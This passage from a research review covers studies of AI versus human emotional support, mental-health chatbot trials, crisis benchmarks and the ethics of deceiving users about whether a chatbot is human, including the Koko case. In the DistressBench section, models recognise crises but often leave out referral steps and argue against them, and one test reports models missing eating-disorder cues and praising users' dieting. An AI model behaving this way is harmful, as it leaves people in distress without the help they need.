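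Participants rated only replies they had asked for, so if they tended to pick AI for situations that are easier to say something comforting about, its ratings would be higher. AI's lead was much smaller against the selected human writers, though that study used different situations, half of them happy ones.

Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people value human empathy because it takes effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person.

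### When people don't get the partner they chose

Everyone in those studies got the partner they chose, so the studies can't show what happens to someone who wants a person and gets a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants described a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them truthfully whether it was a human or an AI, and had them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human listeners and the AI got the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

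The combined analysis covered 944 people. The table shows how many points higher they rated the AI than the human partner.

| Initial choice | Empathy | Enjoyment | Wish to continue | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (616 people) | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Human (328 people) | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.52 |

Only people who had chosen AI rated it above humans on all four measures. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received the replies.

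The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since people who had wanted a human were still more satisfied with the AI. With 328 people, the experiments could also have missed an advantage for the AI smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations on the other measures. There is no evidence that these people found the AI worse than the human they had asked for.

People who choose an AI may find its support better because they already think well of AI. This is likelier than the explanation that getting one's choice makes support feel better, because people assigned to a human gave similar ratings whether or not they had chosen one. If disappointment were the main cause, those who had wanted an AI should have rated the human lower. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned the partner but not the preference, so they can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of existing attitudes. Researchers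 could separate them by giving some people a choice and assigning others, then comparing those who ended up with the same partner.

The human listeners were also a weak comparison. They were paid participants who had been hoping to talk about their own experiences, and they wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. These scores are ratings of the conversation and don't measure relief.

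### Why did most people choose AI this time?

Between 63% and 76% of participants in Shi and colleagues' studies chose AI, while Wenger and colleagues' participants chose humans 57% to 62% of the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think more about being judged than a single written reply does. Participants who chose AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a person, by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale, and almost as emotionally supportive.

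The human partner on offer was also clearly a stranger, another participant in the same study. When Shi and colleagues asked a different group whom they would talk to about personal issues, without specifying a stranger, 82% included a human and 25% included a chatbot. Those who included a human were presumably thinking of friends, relatives or a therapist.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Wenger and colleagues' human writers were strangers too. Labeling the deck only "HUMAN" may have made that easier to forget, and participants didn't have to interact with the writer in real time. They also chose repeatedly, so they could try both sources, while Shi and colleagues' participants chose a partner for only one conversation. Growing enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the share choosing AI was highest in Shi and colleagues' earliest study, in March 2025,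 and lowest in their latest, in spring 2026, although the recruitment site and the order of the questions had changed.

### How one conversation affects the next choice

After the five-minute conversations, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

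The group sizes suggest a different emphasis, because most of the gap seems to come from people who tried a human and liked the idea more than before. Before the conversation, about 68% of people in the AI group and 62% of those in the human group had chosen AI. The AI conversation left that overall share nearly unchanged, while the human conversation lowered it by about 17 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently.

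Their ratings help explain why. People found the human listener much less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points, but not more supportive, and those who had wanted a human were somewhat let down. People found the AI both less judgmental and more supportive than they had expected, including those who had wanted a human. A short conversation can evidently correct a low opinion of either partner.

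### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned some people to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and others to non-personal topics, such as how history shaped technology. The rest could talk about anything. At the start and end of the study, participants said which partners they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues, and they could name more than one.

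| Daily conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Members of the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day but hardly changed their preferences, so getting used to the program doesn't seem to be enough to change them. Personal conversations raised the share choosing AI by 11.6 percentage points and lowered the share choosing a human by 10.3. Open-ended conversations raised AI's share almost as much, although only about a tenth of them were mainly about emotional support. The effect of open-ended conversations on the share choosing a human was less certain.

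The personal group began 11 points more favourable to AI than the non-personal group, even though random assignment should have made the groups similar. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, so uneven dropout may have made the groups less comparable. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences, which deals with part of this problem.

Validation may contribute to the shift. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of extra validation. But the researchers didn't vary validation experimentally, and people who confide more will also receive more of it.

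### Does the relief add up?

De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion. In one experiment, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with another person (d about 0.25 for both), while watching YouTube did not significantly reduce it. The researchers told some people that the chatbot was human. Their loneliness fell slightly more, but only 32 people believed the claim and stayed in the analysis, too few to show whether the belief helped.

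In the longer study, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day for a week to "Jessie", a GPT-4-based companion that remembered earlier conversations. Another 362 people only reported how lonely they felt each day. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale during a session with Jessie. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller but roughly constant over the remaining six.

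The benefit did not clearly build up over the week either. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and at least as quickly among the people who only answered questions. The published abstract describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness".

This helps reconcile the study with the two-week trial in which students became less lonely after texting a fellow student but not after chatting with an AI. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the students' negative mood fell right after they texted either the chatbot or a person. The trial may have slightly favored the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the student pairs had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The review also cites a six-week study in which college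 students who got a wellness companion app reported better well-being than those who did not.

### Does the penalty for a known AI shrink with familiarity?

The AI label might matter less as people get used to confiding in machines. None of these studies tested this directly by giving newcomers and regular users the same replies under AI and human labels. The indirect evidence is mixed. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron, who worked on the choice studies with Wenger, says that frequent AI users were not generally more willing to choose AI empathy. That would fit the 28-day study if the relevant experience is confiding in AI, since using AI for other things did not change people's preferences in that study.

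A good first conversation can quickly raise expectations, but a month of conversations may not keep raising them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions acted warm and eager to form a relationship, with humour and simulated emotion, while others were formal and distant. They also assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

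In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Interest in the warm AI had faded with repeated exposure, an effect called habituation, while people had grown to like the cold AI more. The warm versions also improved mood after a conversation by an average of 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, but their mood benefit declined over the month.

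People felt less understood by the AI over time, by about 1.7 points a week across all versions, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity alone will make an AI seem more empathic to people who know it is an AI. However, everyone knew the partner was an AI, so we can't tell from this study whether the gap between AI and human labels changed. A human partner might also have seemed less understanding after 20 scheduled sessions with a stranger.

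Attachment followed a different course from enjoyment. The warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. Attachment and enjoyment both peaked with a moderately warm version, and the researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

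After four weeks, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health or in loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). They were no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once, so the conversations probably did them little good or harm.

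### Do users withdraw from other people?

If confiding in AI makes people more willing to do it again, they might confide less in friends and family. The strongest evidence for this is the shift in preferences in the 28-day study. But the study measured that shift by what people said they would do, and at the end 72% of the personal-topics group still said they preferred a human.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, looked at other outcomes in the same 981 people. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, but they chose how long to spend, so lonelier people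 may simply have talked to it more. Topics were assigned at random, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy. Surprisingly, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Longer surveys suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted greater emotional isolation later, but it did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

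Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The standardised coefficients were −0.17 and about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the part of the association that runs through in-person contact:

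−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would therefore have only a tiny reduction in well-being by this route, about 0.02 standard deviations. The follow-up survey also measured all three things at the same time, so someone might have lost touch with friends before turning to the chatbot.

A similar problem affects a study of people who use Replika, a companion app. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In interviews, however, users often said they had turned to a companion during periods of loneliness, grief or heartbreak. Comparison groups can account for some of these differences, but they can't easily account for events that nobody posted about, such as a breakup.

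The experiments are somewhat reassuring about shorter periods. In the student trial, texting the chatbot left people no lonelier than writing in a journal did. This finding matters more for someone who would otherwise have texted a friend than for someone with no friends to text.

Using a chatbot can also lead people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

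## Do these effects reach people who need mental-health care?

Chatbot programs have reduced symptoms of depression in several trials, mostly over a few weeks and mostly in people with mild symptoms. Results are conflicting for anxiety and weak for stress. A better mood after one conversation doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, for example, the AI versions that lifted mood more after a conversation left people's emotional health no better than the others did.

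Depression questionnaires also measure more than mood. The PHQ-9, a common one, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has slept badly, lacked energy or lost interest in things. Researchers would have to check whether people who felt better after their first session were also less depressed weeks later to know if an immediate improvement in mood predicts recovery. Trials usually compare group averages, which can show that a program works but not that this early improvement is the reason.

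### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College, designed for people with clinical symptoms. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Therabot sent its users daily prompts, and they could also start conversations themselves.

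Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list on all three.

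The percentages measure what Kirsch calls "response", which can include improvement the chatbot didn't cause. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative, but the difference between the groups still includes the benefits of hope, attention and a daily reminder. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help, which would make the chatbot seem more effective.

Still, for many people the alternative to a chatbot is a waiting list. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But the team also warns that generative AI can become dangerous to users in a crisis if clinicians don't oversee it. A chatbot that needs this oversight can ease the shortage only if supervising its work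 with a patient takes clinicians much less time than treating the patient themselves.

### Trials reported in 2026

About one in eight women has depressive symptoms around pregnancy and birth, according to Shroff (2026) in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that in a year-long test, giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression.

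When people are offered access to a chatbot but not prompted to use it every day, the average effect includes those who seldom open it. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when a health service offers a chatbot than of what regular conversations can do.

Another trial found a benefit against a stronger comparison than a waiting list. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes university students with psychological distress who used a conversational AI platform or attended face-to-face group therapy. After 12 weeks, the AI group had lower anxiety scores than the therapy group. Attention and hope can't easily explain the difference, because group therapy provides them too. But students can use an app at any hour, while group therapy meets at set times, so the AI's availability may explain its advantage, whatever the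 quality of its messages.

Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI used it more, and the bond was indirectly associated with improvement. This could mean that the bond helped, or that students who were getting better grew fonder of the AI.

### Pooled results for depression and anxiety

*Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* (Feng, Hang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 randomised trials whose participants had an average age between 12 and 25. Most of the chatbots selected prepared replies instead of generating new ones. The main effect sizes were g = 0.61 for depression and 0.06 for generalised anxiety. According to the abstract, both were adjusted for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

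The adjusted estimates exaggerate the difference between depression and anxiety. The average effect in the ten trials that measured depression was 0.50. It rose to 0.61 when the researchers dropped an outlier, a trial of a problem-solving program called MYLO, and their check for missing studies didn't change it. For anxiety, the average across ten trials was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.87. Dropping an unusually favourable trial lowered this to 0.17, and allowing for two trials presumed missing lowered it to 0.06. The unadjusted estimates were fairly close, but the anxiety results varied too much between trials to establish an effect.

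Dropping the MYLO trial may also have removed one of the harder tests. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of studies of university students, pooled two comparisons of MYLO with another conversational program and found no reliable extra benefit for depression or anxiety. Users of other chatbots in the review did better than control groups that got little or no help.

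Four other reviews covered different groups. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 adults who had symptoms. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covered 11 trials with 2,220 people. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covered adolescents and young adults, and *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management* covered people with chronic pain. In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot.

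| Review | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, all trials | 0.50 | 0.42 (uncertain) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.03 (no effect) |
| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, little or no help for controls | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 0.46 (uncertain) | — |
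| *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* | 0.43 | — |
| *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management* | 0.25 | 0.56 |

An effect of 0.4 means that the average chatbot user ends up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. The reviews' estimates for depression are similar, which is less reassuring than it looks because some of the reviews share trials. An early trial of Woebot, for example, appears in at least three of them. The effects also vary a lot around the average. *Therapeutic Interaction Features* estimates that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a very large benefit (1.50) to a moderate harm (−0.58).

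The disagreement about anxiety is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues' eight anxiety trials consistently showed almost no effect, while the student review's four comparisons consistently showed a benefit. Feng and colleagues suggest that current chatbots seldom include exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. This could explain why some programs don't reduce anxiety, but not why others do.

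Most of this evidence comes from people without a diagnosis. In Feng and colleagues' review, the benefit for depression was clear in the six trials of people with mild or self-reported symptoms (g = 0.74) and close to zero in two trials of people not selected for symptoms. The near-zero result is unsurprising, because people who aren't depressed have little room to improve. The shortage of clinical samples matters more for health services. Only one depression trial used a clinical sample, and its estimate of 0.91 was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

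The reviews also provide little evidence about programs like Therabot. Eight of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' review tested chatbots that selected prepared replies, and the review does not include Therabot's trial. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a possibly large but statistically uncertain effect of generative chatbots on depression. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots with 6,314 people, but only five of the 19 treatments were tested in clinical populations, and 84% of the effects had no follow-up.

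Feng and colleagues' results also suggest that symptoms and mood can change separately. Chatbots reduced depression, but their effect on positive affect was 0.01, and their effect on negative affect was 0.07 after adjustment. If chatbots relieved depression mainly by making people feel better from day to day, these scores should have improved too. The comparison is rough because different trials measured different outcomes. A program may also help someone sleep or see friends again before their mood improves.

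### Stress, and a chatbot that taught reappraisal

Von Ahlefeldt, Margondai and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, 29 of them randomised, in *Effects of AI Conversational Agents on Stress Reduction*. In about half, lasting stress fell significantly more among chatbot users than in the control group. If chatbots never worked, only about one trial in 40 would show a significant benefit by chance, so some of them probably do work, unless a great many trials that found no benefit went unpublished. The other half may include chatbots that didn't work and trials too small to detect a modest benefit.

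One of the clearer null results is about reappraisal. It comes from *Effects of a Chatbot-Based Intervention on Stress and Health-Related Parameters*, by Schillings, Meißner and colleagues, which tested ELME, a scripted chatbot that taught stress management, mindfulness and attention to bodily signals. The 118 participants had medium to high stress but no psychiatric diagnosis. Half used the chatbot for two sessions of 10 to 20 minutes a day for three weeks, and the others only answered questionnaires.

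Over the six weeks of the study, ELME's users reported more reappraisal and mindfulness than the control group, but the estimated difference in stress was almost exactly zero. The margin of error allows for a fall in stress of about 1.3 points relative to the control group by the end, roughly half a standard deviation, so the trial could have missed a useful effect.

Regression to the mean could also explain much of the ELME group's relative gain in reappraisal. On a scale from 1 to 7, the ELME group began at 4.13 and the control group at 4.43. The statistical model estimates the relative gain at about 0.45 points, so more than half of it was catching up to the control group.

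Even if the gain in reappraisal was real, stress might not have fallen because users completed only 58% of the modules on average, mostly for lack of time, and 22 people reported technical problems. Reappraisal also doesn't reduce people's working hours.

### Patients with schizophrenia

In *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*, Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues (2026) applied Gross's model to people with a much more serious illness. They built Terabot, a Polish-speaking virtual therapist with a face and a voice, before language models became common in such systems. It is unrelated to Therabot.

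The researchers used Gross's model to describe how patients with schizophrenia struggle to regulate their emotions. Earlier studies had found that these patients try to do so too often when their feelings are mild and too seldom when they are strong. They also know fewer strategies, tend to choose unhelpful ones and have trouble carrying them out. A chatbot that waits for patients to ask for help would not help them judge when to regulate their emotions, because they would have to notice the need themselves.

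The study of the chatbot Terabot included 35 inpatients in Warsaw whose condition was stable. The team chose to focus on anger, shame and fear after ten patients discussed which emotions troubled them. Terabot taught patients to recognise these emotions, relax, breathe slowly and reframe what had happened, then gave them tasks to practise. A facilitator sat in on every session to help with practical problems and watch for signs of distress, but gave no emotional support.

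Patients generally found Terabot clear and friendly and its exercises useful, especially the relaxation. They gave it only moderate scores for empathy, and complained that it froze, stuttered and stuck rigidly to its script. The study shows that stable patients will accept such a program with somebody in the room. Because it had no control group and the ward already offered psychoeducation, group therapy and cognitive training, it can't show that Terabot improved patients' emotion regulation.

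### How well do chatbots conduct a therapy session?

Trained people can also rate a chatbot's technique, and early results favoured humans. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a comparison in which 36% of reviewers thought a human therapist understood the patient's internal reality, compared with 19% for ChatGPT-3.5.

A later study found a smaller difference. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes how Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues gave 65 mildly or moderately distressed university students one 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and signalled when the chatbot should move to the next phase. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on a standard 66-point scale of therapist competence, on which 40 is considered adequate.

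The chatbot averaged 38.1 and reached the threshold of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3, just above the threshold. In the six best human studies, scores did not differ significantly from the chatbot's. The chatbot did better than humans at empathy, validation and collaboration, and worse at finding the beliefs behind a problem and fitting the treatment to the person. Language models show much the same strengths and weaknesses in single messages.

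The comparison is indirect because the human therapists had different clients, and their raters could often hear or see the session, while the chatbot's raters read text they knew came from an AI. Herbener also points out that observable skill is not the same as clinical effectiveness.

Limbic, a British company that makes mental-health AI, reported a more favourable result in a trial it designed. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text-based session. An AI with an extra "cognitive layer" outscored both licensed therapists and language models without that layer. Typing suits a language model better than it suits a therapist, who normally listens to and watches the patient. A high score for one session also doesn't show that the patient was less depressed a month later.

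### Do patients have to believe that the helper is human?

People in treatment trials usually know that they are talking to software. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), for example, participants learned beforehand that AI would help provide the stress support. If a chatbot relieves symptoms in people who know it is software, the relief can't require believing that the helper is human.

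This conclusion is sound, but it has two limits. It applies to people who volunteer to use a chatbot, and Shi and colleagues found that AI support worked best for those who had wanted it. It also applies to whole programs, which include exercises as well as comfort. A breathing exercise or a worksheet about negative thoughts can help without anyone thinking that a person cares, just as a self-help book can. Trials of these programs are therefore weaker evidence about whether sympathy helps when people know it comes from a machine.

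These trials also can't show how believing the chatbot was human would change its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that depression scores fall by five points among people who know they are using a chatbot and by three among people on a waiting list. The chatbot's benefit is two points. If users had believed it was human, their scores might have fallen by seven points, five or four. The trial's two-point result is compatible with all three possibilities.

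Comparing a chatbot with human therapists doesn't isolate the effect of belief either. Limbic's trial was reportedly double-blind, which should reduce differences in belief, so it compares the sessions themselves rather than the effect of telling people their partner is human or a chatbot. Herbener calls it an open question whether a chatbot's positive regard serves the same clinical function as a human's.

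### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

Some users of general chatbots need urgent help from a person. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply should do in each case. Three language models then checked the replies against these lists, and the results agreed well with clinicians' judgements.

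The models were better at recognising a crisis than at responding to it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes the problem as a frequent failure to refer users to resources.

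Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete conversations and found some route to human help in 94.5% of them, so that summary is too harsh if readers take it to mean that the chatbots offered no help. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 2% of recognised crises got no referral at any point (0.353 × 0.055). About 6% got none in the final reply, though in some of these conversations the model had mentioned a route earlier. Both figures are much smaller than 35%, but still worrying for a service that many suicidal people might use.

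The typical model met 85% of the criteria for compassion but only 46% of those for de-escalation, which means helping to bring the immediate crisis under control. Average scores were nearly the same whether users were planning to harm themselves or already acting on a plan.

Some of the missing steps may reflect a disagreement about good care. When shown a reply that included a missing step, the models could usually correctly judge that it met the criterion, but they still chose their own reply and often gave arguments for leaving the step out. The scoring also favours longer replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. The leading model's typical reply was 747 words long, which is a lot to read in a crisis.

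*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that in tests by the company Mpathic, models handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. They missed signs of eating disorders when users talked about dieting, discipline or fitness. A supportive chatbot that misses these signs may praise the user's willpower.

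## Should a support service ever let users think they are talking to a person?

A support service should almost certainly not let users think they are talking to a person, at least without their permission. The benefit of the false belief is small and uncertain, and the European Union and several American states now restrict the practice. Still, relief matters to someone in distress, and disclosing that the partner is a chatbot may sometimes reduce it slightly.

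Li and Shih's experiment gives the best estimate of how much benefit users lose by knowing they are talking to a chatbot. Anger fell about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale when people thought a human expert was replying. Validating people's feelings helped almost as much, so a service could make up most of the loss by improving its messages. Honesty may still leave users worse off, since the improved messages would help more if users also thought a person had written them. Even that is uncertain, because Raveendhran and Foulk found less distress when people thought a message came from an AI.

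### The Koko experiment

Koko is a nonprofit service on which people anonymously exchange short supportive messages. In October 2022, it let helpers draft their replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Co-founder Rob Morris described the test the following January in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. Helpers used the model for about 30,000 messages. According to Morris, recipients rated these significantly higher than messages written by humans alone, and response times halved to well under a minute. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ..."

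Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users and that the users were upset when they found out. Edwards noted in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the introduction to Koko's chat server promised "real people who truly get you".

Morris then gave a different account in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, saying that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He said that Koko had explained the bot to users when they joined, and that every message written with its help carried a notice. Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy* quotes him as saying the notice read "Someone replied to you, cowritten by Koko bot".

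That notice was true but could still mislead. Graber-Stiehl (2023) reports that Koko's bot had previously offered helpers simple openings such as "I've been there". During the test, the suggestions were much fuller and were introduced by the words "I'm just a robot", but helpers did not know that GPT-3 had written them. A recipient who knew the old bot might have thought "cowritten" meant a borrowed opening line, although GPT-3 had drafted the whole reply.

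By Morris's later account, Koko users saw the notice and still gave the AI-generated messages higher ratings, but the team found the messages "kind of sterile". Morris had been experimenting with the technology for a year, so he may have noticed its formulas more than somebody reading one reply would. If he is right about the ratings, people often cite Koko for the opposite of what happened. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, for example, says that users disliked the responses once they knew that AI had generated them.

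The ratings are weak evidence either way. In *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), Morris said he had no official data to share. Helpers chose when to use the model, so they may have used it for easier problems. The thread gives a p-value below 0.001 but not the size of the difference. If recipients had rated all 30,000 assisted messages and as many unassisted ones, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations could have produced that p-value (3.3 × √(2/30,000)). Recipients rated each message "good", "okay" or "bad", which doesn't measure whether they felt better.

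The dispute over consent is separate from the ratings. Edwards reports that Morris considered the test exempt from the usual informed consent rules because he did not plan to publish it. Gizmodo adds that the test had no approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people. In *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*, the medical ethicist Art Caplan said it was unclear whether users had known and consented, and that if they had not, the test was "highly unethical". He wanted clear consent, independent review and a warning that the technology was experimental.

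The risk to a recipient is the same whether or not anyone plans to publish. A notice attached to a reply comes too late for consent, because the person has already described the problem and received the message. The explanation at sign-up could have been a better basis for consent, but how much better depends on what it included about the new model.

### Why tell users?

People decide what to confide partly based on who will read it. Someone who agrees to share their troubles with a volunteer they don't know has not agreed to let a company's software process them. Some people also want to talk to a person. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, about 35% of participants chose a human partner, even though that person was a stranger.

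Falsely believing that a chatbot is a person can help only users who care about the difference, and they have the best reason to object to being deceived. If most users don't care who writes the replies, as a service might argue, the service has no reason to deceive them. This argument overlooks that a person can care about the difference and still prefer not to know.

Users may also rely on a relationship that does not exist. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) says that disclosure should help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and trust a system to the right degree. A user who thinks their chat partner is human may expect that partner to worry about them or to notice if they disappear. An anonymous volunteer might do neither, so this is a fairly weak objection to one deceptive message. It is much stronger when the same "person" replies every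 evening for months, and strongest in an emergency, because someone who thinks a human already knows about their plans may not tell anybody else.

There is only limited evidence that people are hurt by discovering that they were talking to a chatbot. When Keung and So told participants that their human counsellor had been a chatbot, ratings of the support fell but stress hardly changed. But those participants had talked for only 50 minutes, and the researchers explained the deception to them. Someone who learned by accident that the partner they had confided in for six months was a program would lose more, and no experiment could ethically create that situation.

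Deception could also harm people who never use the deceptive service, by making them suspect AI help in messages from real people. Rubin and colleagues found that the more people suspected AI help with a message presented as human, the less empathy they perceived in it.

| What the service does | What recipients believe | Added comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every message truthfully | The labels | 80 points |
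| Calls every message human | The labels | 100 points |
| Calls every message human | Any message has an 80% chance of being human | 80 points |
| Calls every message human | Any message has a 50% chance of being human | 50 points |

If comfort rises in proportion to users' belief that a person wrote the message, passing off chatbot messages as human provides no more comfort overall than honesty once users can accurately estimate how common the deception is. If a scandal makes users too suspicious, the deception provides less comfort than honesty, and most of the loss falls on people who received a message from a real person. The same suspicion can spread to services that never lied.

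### When might a false belief be justified?

Someone who is frightened at three in the morning, when no volunteer is awake, might close the window if they saw the label "AI chatbot", but get through the night with a few kind messages from a chatbot they believed was a person. Requiring disclosure to protect this person's autonomy seems harsh if it drives them away. Even a slight loss of comfort would also add up if it affected millions of conversations.

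A service can't easily tell which users would leave if they knew they were talking to a chatbot, so it would have to deceive everyone to keep a few, including people who would have confided more readily in a machine. Mistaking the chatbot for a person could also be most dangerous for frightened users, since chatbots sometimes recognise a crisis without doing everything clinicians would want. It would be better to say plainly that no volunteer is available, offer the chatbot in the meantime and show users how to reach a crisis line.

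A more general argument for exceptions compares the service to a doctor who sometimes lets a patient believe that a sugar pill is medicine because the belief brings relief. Many people would object to the doctor's deception too, since it raises the same problems of consent and trust. Even if that deception is acceptable, the cases differ because a sugar pill has no active ingredient, so any benefit beyond the passage of time has to come from the patient's expectations and the care surrounding the pill. A chatbot's words can help whatever the user believes. In Li and Shih's experiment, anger fell under the AI label too, though some of that drop may have been due to time.

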